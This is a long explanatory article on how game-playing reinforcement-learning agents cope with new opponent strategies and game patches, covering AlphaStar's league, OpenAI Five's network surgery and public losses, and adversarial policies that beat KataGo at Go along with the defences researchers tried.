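Real strategies do not fall into such neat layers, so the researchers also define *Nash clusters*. The strategies in the whole game's equilibrium form the top cluster. Removing them and solving the remaining game gives the next cluster, and so on. If a population contains an entire cluster, any new strategy that beats every member must belong to a stronger cluster. This supports the use of exploiters, which are meant to add the missing strategies around the agent's current level.

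No practical league could contain a whole cluster from the middle skill levels of a complex game. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each strategy signals its number through its early moves, reads the opponent's number, and then wins or loses according to a fixed table. By the same argument, ten minutes of StarCraft allow cycles of at least 2^36,000 strategies. Nobody would play these strategies to win, and an agent that starts from human play is already much stronger than most of them. That may be one reason imitation mattered so much to AlphaStar. In its small-scale experiments, the agent reached an Elo of 1540 when trained with all the human data and 149 with none.

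Czarnecki and colleagues tested the theory on small games such as Connect Four and tic-tac-toe, with about 1,000 sampled agents per game. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size that varied between games, training reached the strongest agents in almost every experiment. They also analysed 900 players from AlphaStar's league and found a similar shape, but they caution that this shape describes the players AlphaStar's training produced and not necessarily StarCraft itself. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), which repeated the population test with data from human games, found that the population size needed did not always match the size of the largest cluster.

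Double oracle can take many rounds to solve even a game with a very simple equilibrium. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) studies a game in which two players each choose a number. The player with the larger number scores 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The equilibrium is to choose the largest number allowed. But the best response to a pool whose largest number is 57 is at most 58, so double oracle raises the largest number in the pool by at most one each round. If the numbers have 20 binary digits, reaching the equilibrium takes on the order of a million rounds. This example limits what double oracle can guarantee, but in practice the method usually finds strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds.

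### Strategies that exploiters miss

The theorem about clusters assumes that the league already contains a full cluster, and nothing in AlphaStar's training ensures this. An exploiter adds only the strategies that reinforcement learning can find from its starting point. Vinyals and colleagues explain that this search is narrow because an agent that has learned to fight with, for example, ground units loses more often when it first tries air units, so it gives them up before it learns to use them well. Human data helps agents learn such strategies, but only ones that people have already played.

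AlphaStar's public games showed gaps in its league training. Huang and colleagues report that top players easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, partly because it rarely scouted. The 17 held-out strategies used to test AlphaStar included a cannon rush, but this did not guarantee a defence against people who used one. Han and colleagues describe another game in which AlphaStar ignored a worker hidden near its base and then lost to an early attack.

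Ding found similar results in the fighting game Street Fighter, training agents with several methods and then training a new exploiter against each finished agent. League training and policy-space response oracles made the agents more robust than simpler methods did, but every exploiter eventually won more than half its games, and those facing league-trained agents won about 94%. Ding concludes that none of the methods came close to a Nash equilibrium.

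ROA-Star provides the best evidence on the other side. Its exploiters covered more strategies, and after ten days of training its worst result against any player in the two leagues was 44%. After 50 days, three professionals could not find a reliable way to beat it in 20 games each. Directing exploiters towards neglected strategies works better than letting them search freely. But the directions come from 193 human strategies on a single map, so the agent could still be unprepared for a strategy outside that set.

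A patch would change the game's payoffs, and the cluster theorem, like the Nash guarantee, holds only for a fixed set of payoffs. The past players in the league would still run, but their recorded win rates would be out of date, and the exploiters would have to start their search again.

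## Dota 2: patches, new heroes and thousands of human opponents

OpenAI trained agents for Dota 2 from 2017 to 2019. During that time, human players kept looking for ways to beat the agents, and Valve, the game's developer, kept changing the game. The project therefore had to deal with strategy shift and content shift at the same time.

In the standard game, two teams of five each try to destroy the Ancient, a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, a *hero*, and buys items that make it stronger. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along three lanes towards the enemy base, and towers defend each base. OpenAI notes in *OpenAI Five* (2018) that the game changes about once every two weeks.

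### Three ways to beat the one-on-one bot

OpenAI's first public Dota 2 agent played one-on-one games and learned mostly by self-play. In August 2017 it beat several top professionals, including Arteezy (10–0) and Sumail, a leading one-on-one player (6–0). OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) also describes how people beat the agent.

A few days before those matches, a professional called Pajkatt had won one of three games against the bot by buying a magic wand unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight and used the wand and other items to restore his health. The bot was normally good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand. OpenAI had given it a list of a few dozen sets of items to train with, and the team added this one, which had been missing.

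At a live event that month, players tried to beat the bot by any means over more than 1,000 games. Three types of exploit worked:

- **Creep pulling.** The player repeatedly got the bot's creeps to chase them as soon as the creeps appeared. Dozens of creeps ended up following the player around the map, and the bot's tower eventually fell.
- **Speed items.** Two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, made the player much faster than the bot at the start. This allowed a quick first kill, and the player then had to use the head start to get a second.
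- **Early razes.** Several strong players killed the bot at the lowest level by landing three to five razes, a damaging spell, in quick succession. This took skill more than surprise.

All three are strategy shifts, and they show that the professional matches had revealed little about the bot's weaknesses. OpenAI thought it could fix each exploit by adding the missing situation to training, as it had done with the wand. But for the five-player game, it expected to need a system that could handle strange situations the system had never seen.

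Self-play also taught the newest bot to bait copies of itself into attacking. As a result, the day before the Sumail match, it kept losing health to the first wave of creeps. The team used an older version for the first wave until more self-play taught the bot to counter the bait.

### Randomized training games

In March 2017, an early version of the bot could beat scripted bots but not people. OpenAI then randomized the health, speed, starting level and other properties of units in training games, and the bot began to beat people. Later, when one test player was beating it consistently, the team increased the randomization and the player started to lose.

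In plain self-play, both copies start with equal health and speed, so the agent gets little practice against much faster opponents. Randomly changing these values creates such fights without anyone having to think of a strategy that leads to them, but it doesn't expose the agent to the strategy itself. The bot had trained with random speeds before the live event, and players with speed items still beat it. A faster copy of the bot may be poor preparation for a person who has planned the whole opening around speed.

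OpenAI's evidence consists of two before-and-after accounts, so other improvements to the bot may explain part of the gain. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) list further randomizations for the five-player agent, including its heroes, their items and the health of a powerful neutral monster. They also assigned heroes to random lanes, because the agent tended to move all five down one lane together. When they tested this last change separately, it made little difference.

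### Which past versions to play

The five-player agent, OpenAI Five, used a copy of the same network for each of its five heroes. The latest version played 80% of its training games against itself and, to limit forgetting, the other 20% against past versions.

To choose among N past versions, Berner and colleagues gave each version i a quality score q(i) and picked it with probability

p(i) = e^q(i) / (sum of e^q over all past versions).

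Every ten training iterations, the current agent joined the pool with a score equal to the highest already there. If a past version won a game, its score stayed the same. If it lost, its score changed to

q(i) − η / (N · p(i)), with η = 0.01.

Dividing by p(i) corrects for how often the agent meets each version. If the agent beats version i with probability w, then q(i) falls by an average of p(i) · w · η / (N · p(i)) = ηw / N per game against past versions. The average fall is therefore proportional to w, and a version does not keep a high score just because it is rarely chosen.

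Suppose three past versions start with equal scores, and the agent beats them 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. After 1,000 games against this pool, their scores fall by about 3.0, 1.7 and 0.7. The agent then plays them in about 7%, 25% and 68% of its games against the pool. AlphaStar's prioritized sampling also favours hard opponents, but it uses current win rates, while these scores accumulate over time.

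One weakness of the rule is that scores never rise. If the agent forgets how to beat an old version that already has a low score, it will rarely face that version until the other scores fall too. The pool also contains only the agent's own past versions, with no exploiters like those in AlphaStar's league.

### Surgery: keeping a trained network when the game changes

A patch can add items, abilities or whole heroes, and the network may need new inputs or outputs to handle them. Restarting training from scratch is safe, but OpenAI Five took months to train. Berner and colleagues therefore developed methods they call *surgery*, which turn the old network into a larger one that behaves the same way at first.

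Suppose a layer of the network takes inputs x and computes y = Wx, where W is a table of learned weights. A patch adds an item, and the developers add inputs that describe it. They extend the table with a column of zeros for each new input:

new W = [W 0].

The zeros cancel whatever the new inputs contain, so y and everything computed from it stay the same. If the new information is useful, training changes the zeros to other values.

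When the researchers added units inside the network, they set the weights leading into the new units to random values so that the units could learn different things. They set the weights leading out to zero, so the new units didn't affect the next layer at first. They could not use this exact method when they doubled the size of the network's memory, because the memory feeds back into itself. They used small random weights instead, choosing the largest that did not noticeably weaken the agent.

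An agent's outputs can change too. In an early version, one output chose both where a hero should move and where it should place a ward, an object that reveals part of the map. The agent often dropped wards in the direction it was walking. *OpenAI Five Benchmark* (OpenAI, 2018) describes how the team split this output into two identical copies, which could then learn separately.

The aim of surgery is to preserve the agent's behaviour. Let E turn a game state s into the inputs of the old network π, and let E′ and π′ be the new versions. Where exact surgery is possible, it ensures that

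π′(E′(s)) = π(E(s)) for every game state s.

The agent chooses each action with the same probability as before. Its strength is also the same if only the network has changed, but if a patch has changed the game, the same actions may have worse results. No initial setting of the weights can prevent this, so the agent has to learn the new game by playing it.

Berner and colleagues found that the old policy usually played well enough after a patch to adapt smoothly. Where possible, they introduced a change gradually, raising the share of training games that included it from 0% to 100%. The gradual approach mattered when they gave the agent control of buyback, which had been scripted. The agent used buyback badly at first, so without a gradual introduction it adapted its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused it. If the agent's rating fell during a gradual change, the team went back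 and tried again more slowly.

The agent also played against its past versions, and the team had to perform the same surgery on every one of them, because a version damaged in the process would remain a weak opponent forever. After each surgery, the team set the learning rate to zero for several hours so that the training system could settle before the weights began to change.

### What surgery saved, and what it cost

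The researchers performed more than twenty surgeries in ten months, including some for three major game versions, 7.19, 7.20 and 7.21. They moved to version 7.21d eight days before OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019.

To check what surgery had cost, the team then trained a new agent, called Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the game.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
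|---|---|---|
| Training time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Computing used to update the network (petaflop/s-days) | 770 | 150 |
| Surgeries | More than 20 | None |

Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training it. Berner and colleagues conclude that the agent with surgery had levelled off at a lower skill than an agent trained from scratch could reach. But restarting after each of the twenty changes would have taken about 40 months, although they say they would probably have made fewer changes if they had needed to restart each time.

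It is unclear how much of Rerun's advantage was due to patches, because OpenAI Five had also gone through many experiments with its training settings, some of which failed, while Rerun used a simpler plan based on what the team had learned. Surgery also could not easily remove parts of a network, so 128 parameters from an abandoned experiment stayed in place. When a team member later set them to zero, the agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered version.

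The team also never measured how much strength the agent lost on the day of a patch. The published skill curve rates all earlier agents on the final version of the game, which puts them at a disadvantage. *OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions* (OpenAI, 2019) reports a 99.9% win rate for the final agent against the 2018 one, a figure with the same problem. According to the post, the team had no other way to compare agents trained on different game versions.

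New heroes were harder for the agent to adapt to than most patches. OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, and the agent reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new ones. It was improving too slowly to reach professional level in time for the OG match, so the team went back to a smaller set. They also dropped the hero Lich, whose abilities had changed significantly in version 7.20, leaving 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

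In a separate experiment, early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, which suggested that more heroes need not be a serious obstacle. But the test covered only the early stages, when the agent was still learning skills that all heroes share. Adding a hero late in training is different because every opponent already plays the other heroes well.

### The game in which the audience chose the heroes

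Before a normal game, the teams take turns choosing heroes. In August 2018, OpenAI Five chose its own heroes for the first two games against a team of very strong players, four of whom had played professionally. It won both games. For the third game, the audience deliberately chose a bad combination of heroes for the agent. Before play began, the agent estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%. The estimate rose to 17% at one point, but the agent lost after almost 36 minutes.

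The loss is weak evidence that unfamiliar play confused the agent. OpenAI Five trained with randomly chosen heroes, and it predicted the loss before the game started. A good human team might also have lost with those heroes. The result is more useful for interpreting the first two wins. The agent began those games with an estimated 95% and 76% chance of winning, so its choice of heroes had probably given it a large advantage.

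### 7,215 wins and 42 losses

From 18 to 21 April 2019, a few days after the OG match, OpenAI let the public play against the agent in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. OpenAI knew that people could exploit its one-on-one bot and wanted to find out whether they could also exploit OpenAI Five. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, the agent did not learn during the event, so every team faced the same policy.

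Berner and colleagues report that the agent played 3,193 teams in 7,257 games and won 99.4% of them. Players abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games counted as wins, some as soon as both sides had chosen their heroes. Most of these players probably left because they expected to lose, but a few left for technical or personal reasons. Excluding the abandoned games, the agent won 4,075 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%.

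Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team was responsible for ten of the bot's losses. Berner and colleagues count 29 winning teams, so the other 28 shared 32 wins, and most of them won only once.

According to ONE Esports, the ten-win team spread its players out across the lanes and avoided fighting the agent's heroes, which were very strong in large battles. The players killed the agent's creeps before the creeps could reach the team's base, because the base's buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby. They also used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to attack buildings and then get away. Once the agent's Ancient was exposed, they used items chosen for damaging buildings to destroy it before the agent could defend it.

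The ten wins came in a row, so luck is a poor explanation. Even a team with an even chance in each game would win ten particular games in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. The streak suggests a real weakness that the team could exploit repeatedly, though it is barely visible in the 99.4% average.

It is harder to say how many other teams could have done the same. GamesBeat puts the winning players' average rating at 6,500, far above that of most players, so the strategy may have needed great skill as well as the right idea. But teams played only 2.3 games each on average, which left little time to find a weakness and practise using it. Players were already sharing ideas on Reddit and Discord, so the agent's win rate might have fallen if the Arena had stayed open for another month.

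The losses also don't show whether more training would have solved the problem. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that the agent could still learn to handle invisibility, but that its scripted parts, including the order in which it bought items, were a weakness training would not change. The Arena also used the restricted set of heroes, so the agent faced thousands of new opponents but very little new content.

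### Heroes missing from training

In *Honor of Kings Arena*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested more directly how an agent handles changed content. Honor of Kings is a mobile game similar to Dota, and their research version offers 20 heroes for one-on-one games. They trained an agent to play a hero called Diaochan against a scripted bot that also played Diaochan. The agent won 90% of these games.

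They then changed one hero at a time. In the first test, the agent still played Diaochan but the scripted bot played other heroes. In the second, the agent had to control the other heroes. Its win rate fell sharply in both tests, and against some heroes it was zero. The second test is a more drastic change because the same button can do something different for another hero. The first test changes the game's content as well as the opponent, because the new hero has abilities that never appeared in training.

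Training on five heroes instead of one improved the results, as did combining five separately trained agents into one network. Neither solved the problem, and some pairings remained at zero. The 20 test heroes included the five used in training, so part of the improvement came from heroes that were no longer new.

The results show that an agent's success against one hero may be almost useless for predicting its success against another. These agents had encountered far less variety than OpenAI Five, so it would be wrong to infer from them how a broadly trained agent would cope with a new hero.

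Wei and colleagues also changed the opponent while keeping the content the same. They trained an exploiter against an agent that won 91% of its games against the scripted bot. The exploiter beat that agent in every game but won only 81% of its games against the scripted bot, and its results against the bot varied much more.

### A patch in a game without opponents

Slay the Spire 2 lets researchers study content shift alone, because it has no opposing player whose strategy could change after a patch. The player builds a deck of cards and uses it in a series of battles against computer-controlled enemies.

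In *AlphaDefect*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network for each of the game's six characters. The network for the Defect won 76.7% of its runs at the highest difficulty on version 0.111.0 and, without further training, 76.9% on version 0.113.1.

The two tests used different random seeds, which determine the cards, enemies and events in each run. On a second set of 1,000 seeds, the same network won 77.8% of runs on the old version and 74.8% on the new one. Chance could explain that difference. Together, the tests are consistent with a loss of a few points but rule out a collapse like the one in Honor of Kings.

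The network's success may come from how it represents cards. It learns a separate representation for each card's identity number and also receives a list of the card's properties, such as its cost, type and effects, so a new card starts out close to similar cards from training. To prepare for the new version, the researchers only had to extend the lists of identities and properties. They did not test a network without the property list, so it is uncertain how much the list helped. The patch may also have been easy for the Defect, because some of the new content came with a new character, the Fool.

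When the researchers used the Fool's network to play the Necrobinder, it won none of 192 runs. On average it reached floor 17 of about 50, roughly as far as it had got with the Fool very early in training. Each character has its own cards and ways of winning, so changing character alters most of what the agent has to do. A network trained from scratch for the Necrobinder won 63.1% of its runs. The researchers did not test whether starting from the Fool's network would have saved time.

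### Fixing an exploit in hours

OpenAI could spend months on one agent, but a company with a game on sale may need to fix a weakness the same day. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Electronic Arts (EA) trained to position the goalkeeper in its football game EA SPORTS FC 25. If players find a reliable way to score against the agent, developers can retrain it in two to four hours, compared with about 12 hours for full training.

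*Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which developers first build a training scenario that reproduces the problem. They then train a new network on data that comes half from this scenario and half from earlier training. The saved data is meant to keep the new network from losing skills the goalkeeper already had. Unlike surgery, which keeps the old network's weights, this method discards them and keeps the agent's past experience.

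The researchers fixed three problems found by testers, one after another. The table shows how often the goalkeeper succeeded in each situation.

| Situation | Before | After fix 1 | After fix 2 | After fix 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Problem 1 | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Problem 2 | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
| Problem 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |

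Each fix improved the situation it targeted, though the third problem was so difficult that the researchers consider 14% close to the best possible result. The fixes had little effect on the original training situations, but the first fix made the second problem worse, and later fixes undid part of the earlier gains. To catch such side effects, EA keeps a set of 344 test situations and adds a new one whenever testers find a problem.

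The 2026 report warns that repeated fixes bring diminishing returns and a growing risk of forgetting, and it treats adapting to patches as an unsolved problem. The method is better suited to fixing exploits than to adapting to patches, because an exploit leaves the game unchanged, so the saved data stays accurate. After a patch that changed how the ball moves, half of the training data would describe the old version of the game.

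## Go: one unfamiliar strategy that beats a superhuman program

Go has no patches, new characters or new maps, so if an unchanged program begins to lose, its opponents' strategies must have changed. This happened to KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any person. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of games, even though that opponent loses to amateurs.

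Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group. An empty point enclosed by a group is an *eye*. A group with two eyes is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

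### How KataGo learns

KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains the program in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. A tree search then improves on these first guesses. It plays out promising moves and replies, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and revises its choice of move. Each pass through the tree is called a *visit*, so the number of visits per move measures how much KataGo searches.

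KataGo plays against itself using this search. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger, and the process repeats.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked the strongest KataGo network of the time. Training it had taken the equivalent of over 15,000 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU. They estimate that even without search, it played about as well as a top-100 European player. With a search of 4,096 visits per move, it was much stronger than the best humans.

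### Training an adversary against a frozen copy

An *adversarial policy*, or exploiter, is a policy trained to make a particular opponent play badly. Wang and colleagues call theirs the adversary and its target the victim. The adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access.

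The adversary learned from games against a frozen KataGo. It trained only on its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. A program that plays itself can use its own network to predict the other side's replies, but the adversary's network would have predicted KataGo's replies wrongly. Its search therefore used its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network for KataGo's moves. To save computing power, the standard version of this search treated KataGo as if it played without search.

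The adversary's network started out random and would have lost almost every game to the full-strength KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first matched it against an early, weak version. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it to a later version, and then to versions with more search. KataGo's training method also helped, because it teaches the network to predict details such as who will own each point, so the adversary could learn even from games it lost.

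The first adversary was trained for 20 GPU-days, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers prevented KataGo from passing while that could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

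They repeated the attack against KataGo with the passing fix and got a very different adversary, which took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The table shows this adversary's results against the original KataGo, without the fix.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
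| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move. More visits did not help it, so it was not winning by looking further ahead than KataGo.

### The ring of stones

The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows how the attack, known as the *cyclic attack*, unfolds:

1. The adversary builds a small group of stones.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's own stones form a closed ring.
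3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. KataGo passes up many chances to save the ring, and the adversary fills its last liberty and captures it.

The ring is so large that losing it decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and Wang and colleagues found that this estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

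Wu's explanation is that the network relies on rules of thumb that fail when a group closes into a loop. One such rule identifies false eyes, which look like eyes but don't protect a group. An eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it, because the opponent can then cut the surrounding stones apart. In a loop, those stones may still connect around the other side, so an eye that looks false can be real. People find this confusing too, but Wu says they usually understand it soon after someone explains it.

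A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggests how the opposite error could arise. If the network counts eyes by passing partial totals from stone to stone, it could count the same eye twice as a total travels round the ring, and so treat a doomed group as completely safe. This is a hypothesis, but Wang and colleagues found a related pattern in KataGo when they compared its internal activity on two boards that differed by one stone, which either completed or broke a ring. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, then differed strongly in a few parts of the 26th.

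Self-play had given KataGo little chance to correct the error. Wu thinks rings probably appeared in its training games, but very rarely. Both sides also used the same network. If that network misjudges a ring as safe, it does so for both players, and the opponent has no reason to try to capture it. The game then ends without revealing the mistake.

Human opponents had not revealed the weakness either. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it as a practice partner and to analyse games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before them, in about three years of use, whereas one team found a weakness in OpenAI's Dota 2 agent within four days. Go players probably missed it because someone trying to play well would seldom attempt such a strange plan.

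### A weak player that beats a strong one

The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had not trained against either program. These rates are low, but its search was still predicting KataGo's replies, so its predictions were repeatedly wrong.

People transferred the strategy much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the adversary's game records. Without a computer's help, he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt in the same way. According to a post in the forum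 thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a mid-level amateur also reported success with it.

Yet the adversary is a poor player that loses to novices. The results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. A single rating for each player can't describe this cycle. On the Elo scale, a 97.3% win rate would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, and the amateurs who beat the adversary would have to be rated higher still.

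The cycle here includes both a superhuman program and beginners, so an exploiter can be far below its target's level. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture, in which cycles become rarer towards the best play, would suggest instead that a program as strong as KataGo is mostly free of this problem. The strongest ordinary players may still form few cycles with one another.

The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* goes further and argues that programs beaten by strong human players shouldn't be called superhuman. That depends on whether "superhuman" describes average results or the worst case. KataGo is superhuman against people who play normal Go, but not against people who know the cyclic attack.

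### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses for a Go program. For each defense, they measured how often the old attack won, then trained a new attack against the defended program. The table gives the adversary's win rates.

| Defence | Original attack | Newly trained attack, against 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions (May 2024 network) | 0% | 56% |
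| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A few per cent | 42% |
| A vision transformer network | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% |

From December 2022, KataGo's official training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023 the latest network won 94.1% of its games against the original adversary, even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of its games against the same network when that network searched with 4,096 visits.

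Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training data, and the researchers trained another adversary that beat the May 2024 network. In one case, retraining the old adversary raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence.

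One reason for the slow progress may be that KataGo learns to recognise a lost ring by working backwards from its capture. Wu, posting on the forum as lightvector, wrote that an improved network had mainly got better at positions close to the final capture. An attacker could still win by making the capture inevitable much earlier. Correct judgements would have to spread back to those earlier positions over many rounds of training.

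Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. An adversary that started from an earlier, non-cyclic version learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo appears to play as if it could capture a stone in return, but Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This *gift attack* won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which the researchers consider KataGo superhuman. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more. KataGo was vulnerable even though it had trained under the repetition rule and its network receives a marker for the moves the rule forbids.

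In *iterated adversarial training*, an adversary learns to beat the current program, the program learns to beat that adversary, and the two steps repeat. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds. In each, the program played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and it soon won over 95% of its games against that adversary at 256 visits.

The last adversary nevertheless won 90% of its games against the final program, and 42% when the program used 65,536 visits. Training it took 26% as much compute as training the program. The researchers then trained a separate adversary that had no access to the earlier rounds. It used less than 5% of the program's training compute and won 81% of games at 512 visits, again by capturing a ring.

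KataGo's network is mainly convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails for very large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

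The original adversary won only 2.5% of its games against the new transformer program, but this is weak evidence of a better defence, because it had done about as badly against ELF OpenGo, a convolutional program that people can beat with the cyclic attack. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of its games.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness and that self-play is a likely candidate. A 2025 test by Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, complicates that explanation. They trained two Go networks on a million human games, without self-play, and had each network play the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost to the attack in 70.4% of games, so a network can have the weakness without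 learning from self-play. The shared cause may be that human games and self-play both contain too few rings.

Their second network, which mixed convolutional and transformer layers, lost to the attack in only 23.9% of games. The type of network therefore seems to matter, at least against this adversary. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network, and Tseng and colleagues tested defences that looked even better until new adversaries were trained against them.

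### How the repeated rounds compare with a league

Iterated adversarial training resembles a small version of AlphaStar's league, with one main agent and one main exploiter training in turn, but the Go version had much less variety. AlphaStar's main exploiters restarted from an imitation policy after each attempt, which gave them a chance to find a different strategy. Each Go adversary continued training from the previous one, and all of them attacked rings of stones.

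Their attacks varied in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. These differences hardly change how difficult the defence is for a person, but what the program had learned about one variation did not carry over reliably to the next.

Finding attacks also used 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them, which limited how many attacks the program could practise against. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight got stuck and did fairly badly against the programs they were meant to beat, so those programs looked robust. But the last adversary beat every program in the series, even with a lot of search. As in StarCraft, an exploiter's failure was sometimes better evidence of its own weakness than of its target's strength.

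Tseng and colleagues suggest that policy-space response oracles, or methods that approximate a Nash equilibrium, might automatically discover cyclic attacks and train agents to withstand them. None of these experiments tested that in Go. Ding's Street Fighter results are a reason for caution, because new exploiters still beat agents trained with either a league or policy-space response oracles.

### Would more search or more rounds close the gap?

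More search helps KataGo resist these attacks, but the undefended program improves slowly. The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, more than 2,400 times as many as 4,096. Its win rate fell from 82% to 72% between the two highest search settings, but with only 50 games at each, chance could explain the drop. Adding much more search is impractical because one move at 10 million visits already takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

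More search helps a program more if it has also trained against the attack. The adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits won only 27% at 65,536, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. The win rate of the separately trained adversary in the nine-round experiment fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. This is probably because a program that has learned to recognise the last stages of an attack only has to search far enough ahead to reach a position its network judges correctly.

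But attackers can also prepare for more search. The newer adversary that faced the May 2024 network won 56% of games at 65,536 visits, a higher rate than its predecessor achieved against an older network. Tseng and colleagues found that when the program's search increased from 256 to 1,024 visits, training an attack took slightly more than four times as much compute, so the attacker's compute grew roughly in proportion to the defender's. The attacker uses that extra compute only once, during training, while the defender has to run the extra search on every move.

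Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more adversarial training could make exploiting KataGo take too much computing power to be practical, because retraining their adversary took more computing power for each percentage point gained than the first attack had. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and they suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might be sufficient for a defense.

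Their nine rounds give mixed support. When the final program used 4,096 visits, the separately trained adversary won only 4% of games, even after 1,401 GPU-days of training. The original program had lost almost every game at this setting to an adversary trained for 2,223 GPU-days. When the final program used only 256 visits, the new adversary passed a 60% win rate within 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended program. So the training made attacks harder mainly when the program also searched deeply, and even then the last adversary of the series won 42% of games.

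Wu doubts that adding examples can eliminate the weakness. Rings vary in size, in their eyes and liberties, and in how they interact with two or three other groups, and each variation multiplies the number of cases. Nine rounds sample only a small part of that space, so we can't rule out success after 900, but there was no sign that new attacks were running out.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has continued to improve. Its training website lists over 95 million training games and new, stronger networks from March and April 2026. In August 2026, *Transformers are here*, from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reported that KataGo had released transformer-based networks. AI Sensei had already begun to use them and found fewer misreadings in complicated fights.

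None of this measures how well the new networks withstand an exploiter. The website calculates its ratings from games among KataGo's own networks, which might inflate them slightly, according to the site. It uses a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but networks from one training run could all misjudge the same ring of stones. Switching to transformers doesn't guarantee robustness either, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost to the cyclic attack. The newest KataGo network they attacked was from May 2024, so the 2026 networks may be harder or easier to beat than their win rates suggest.

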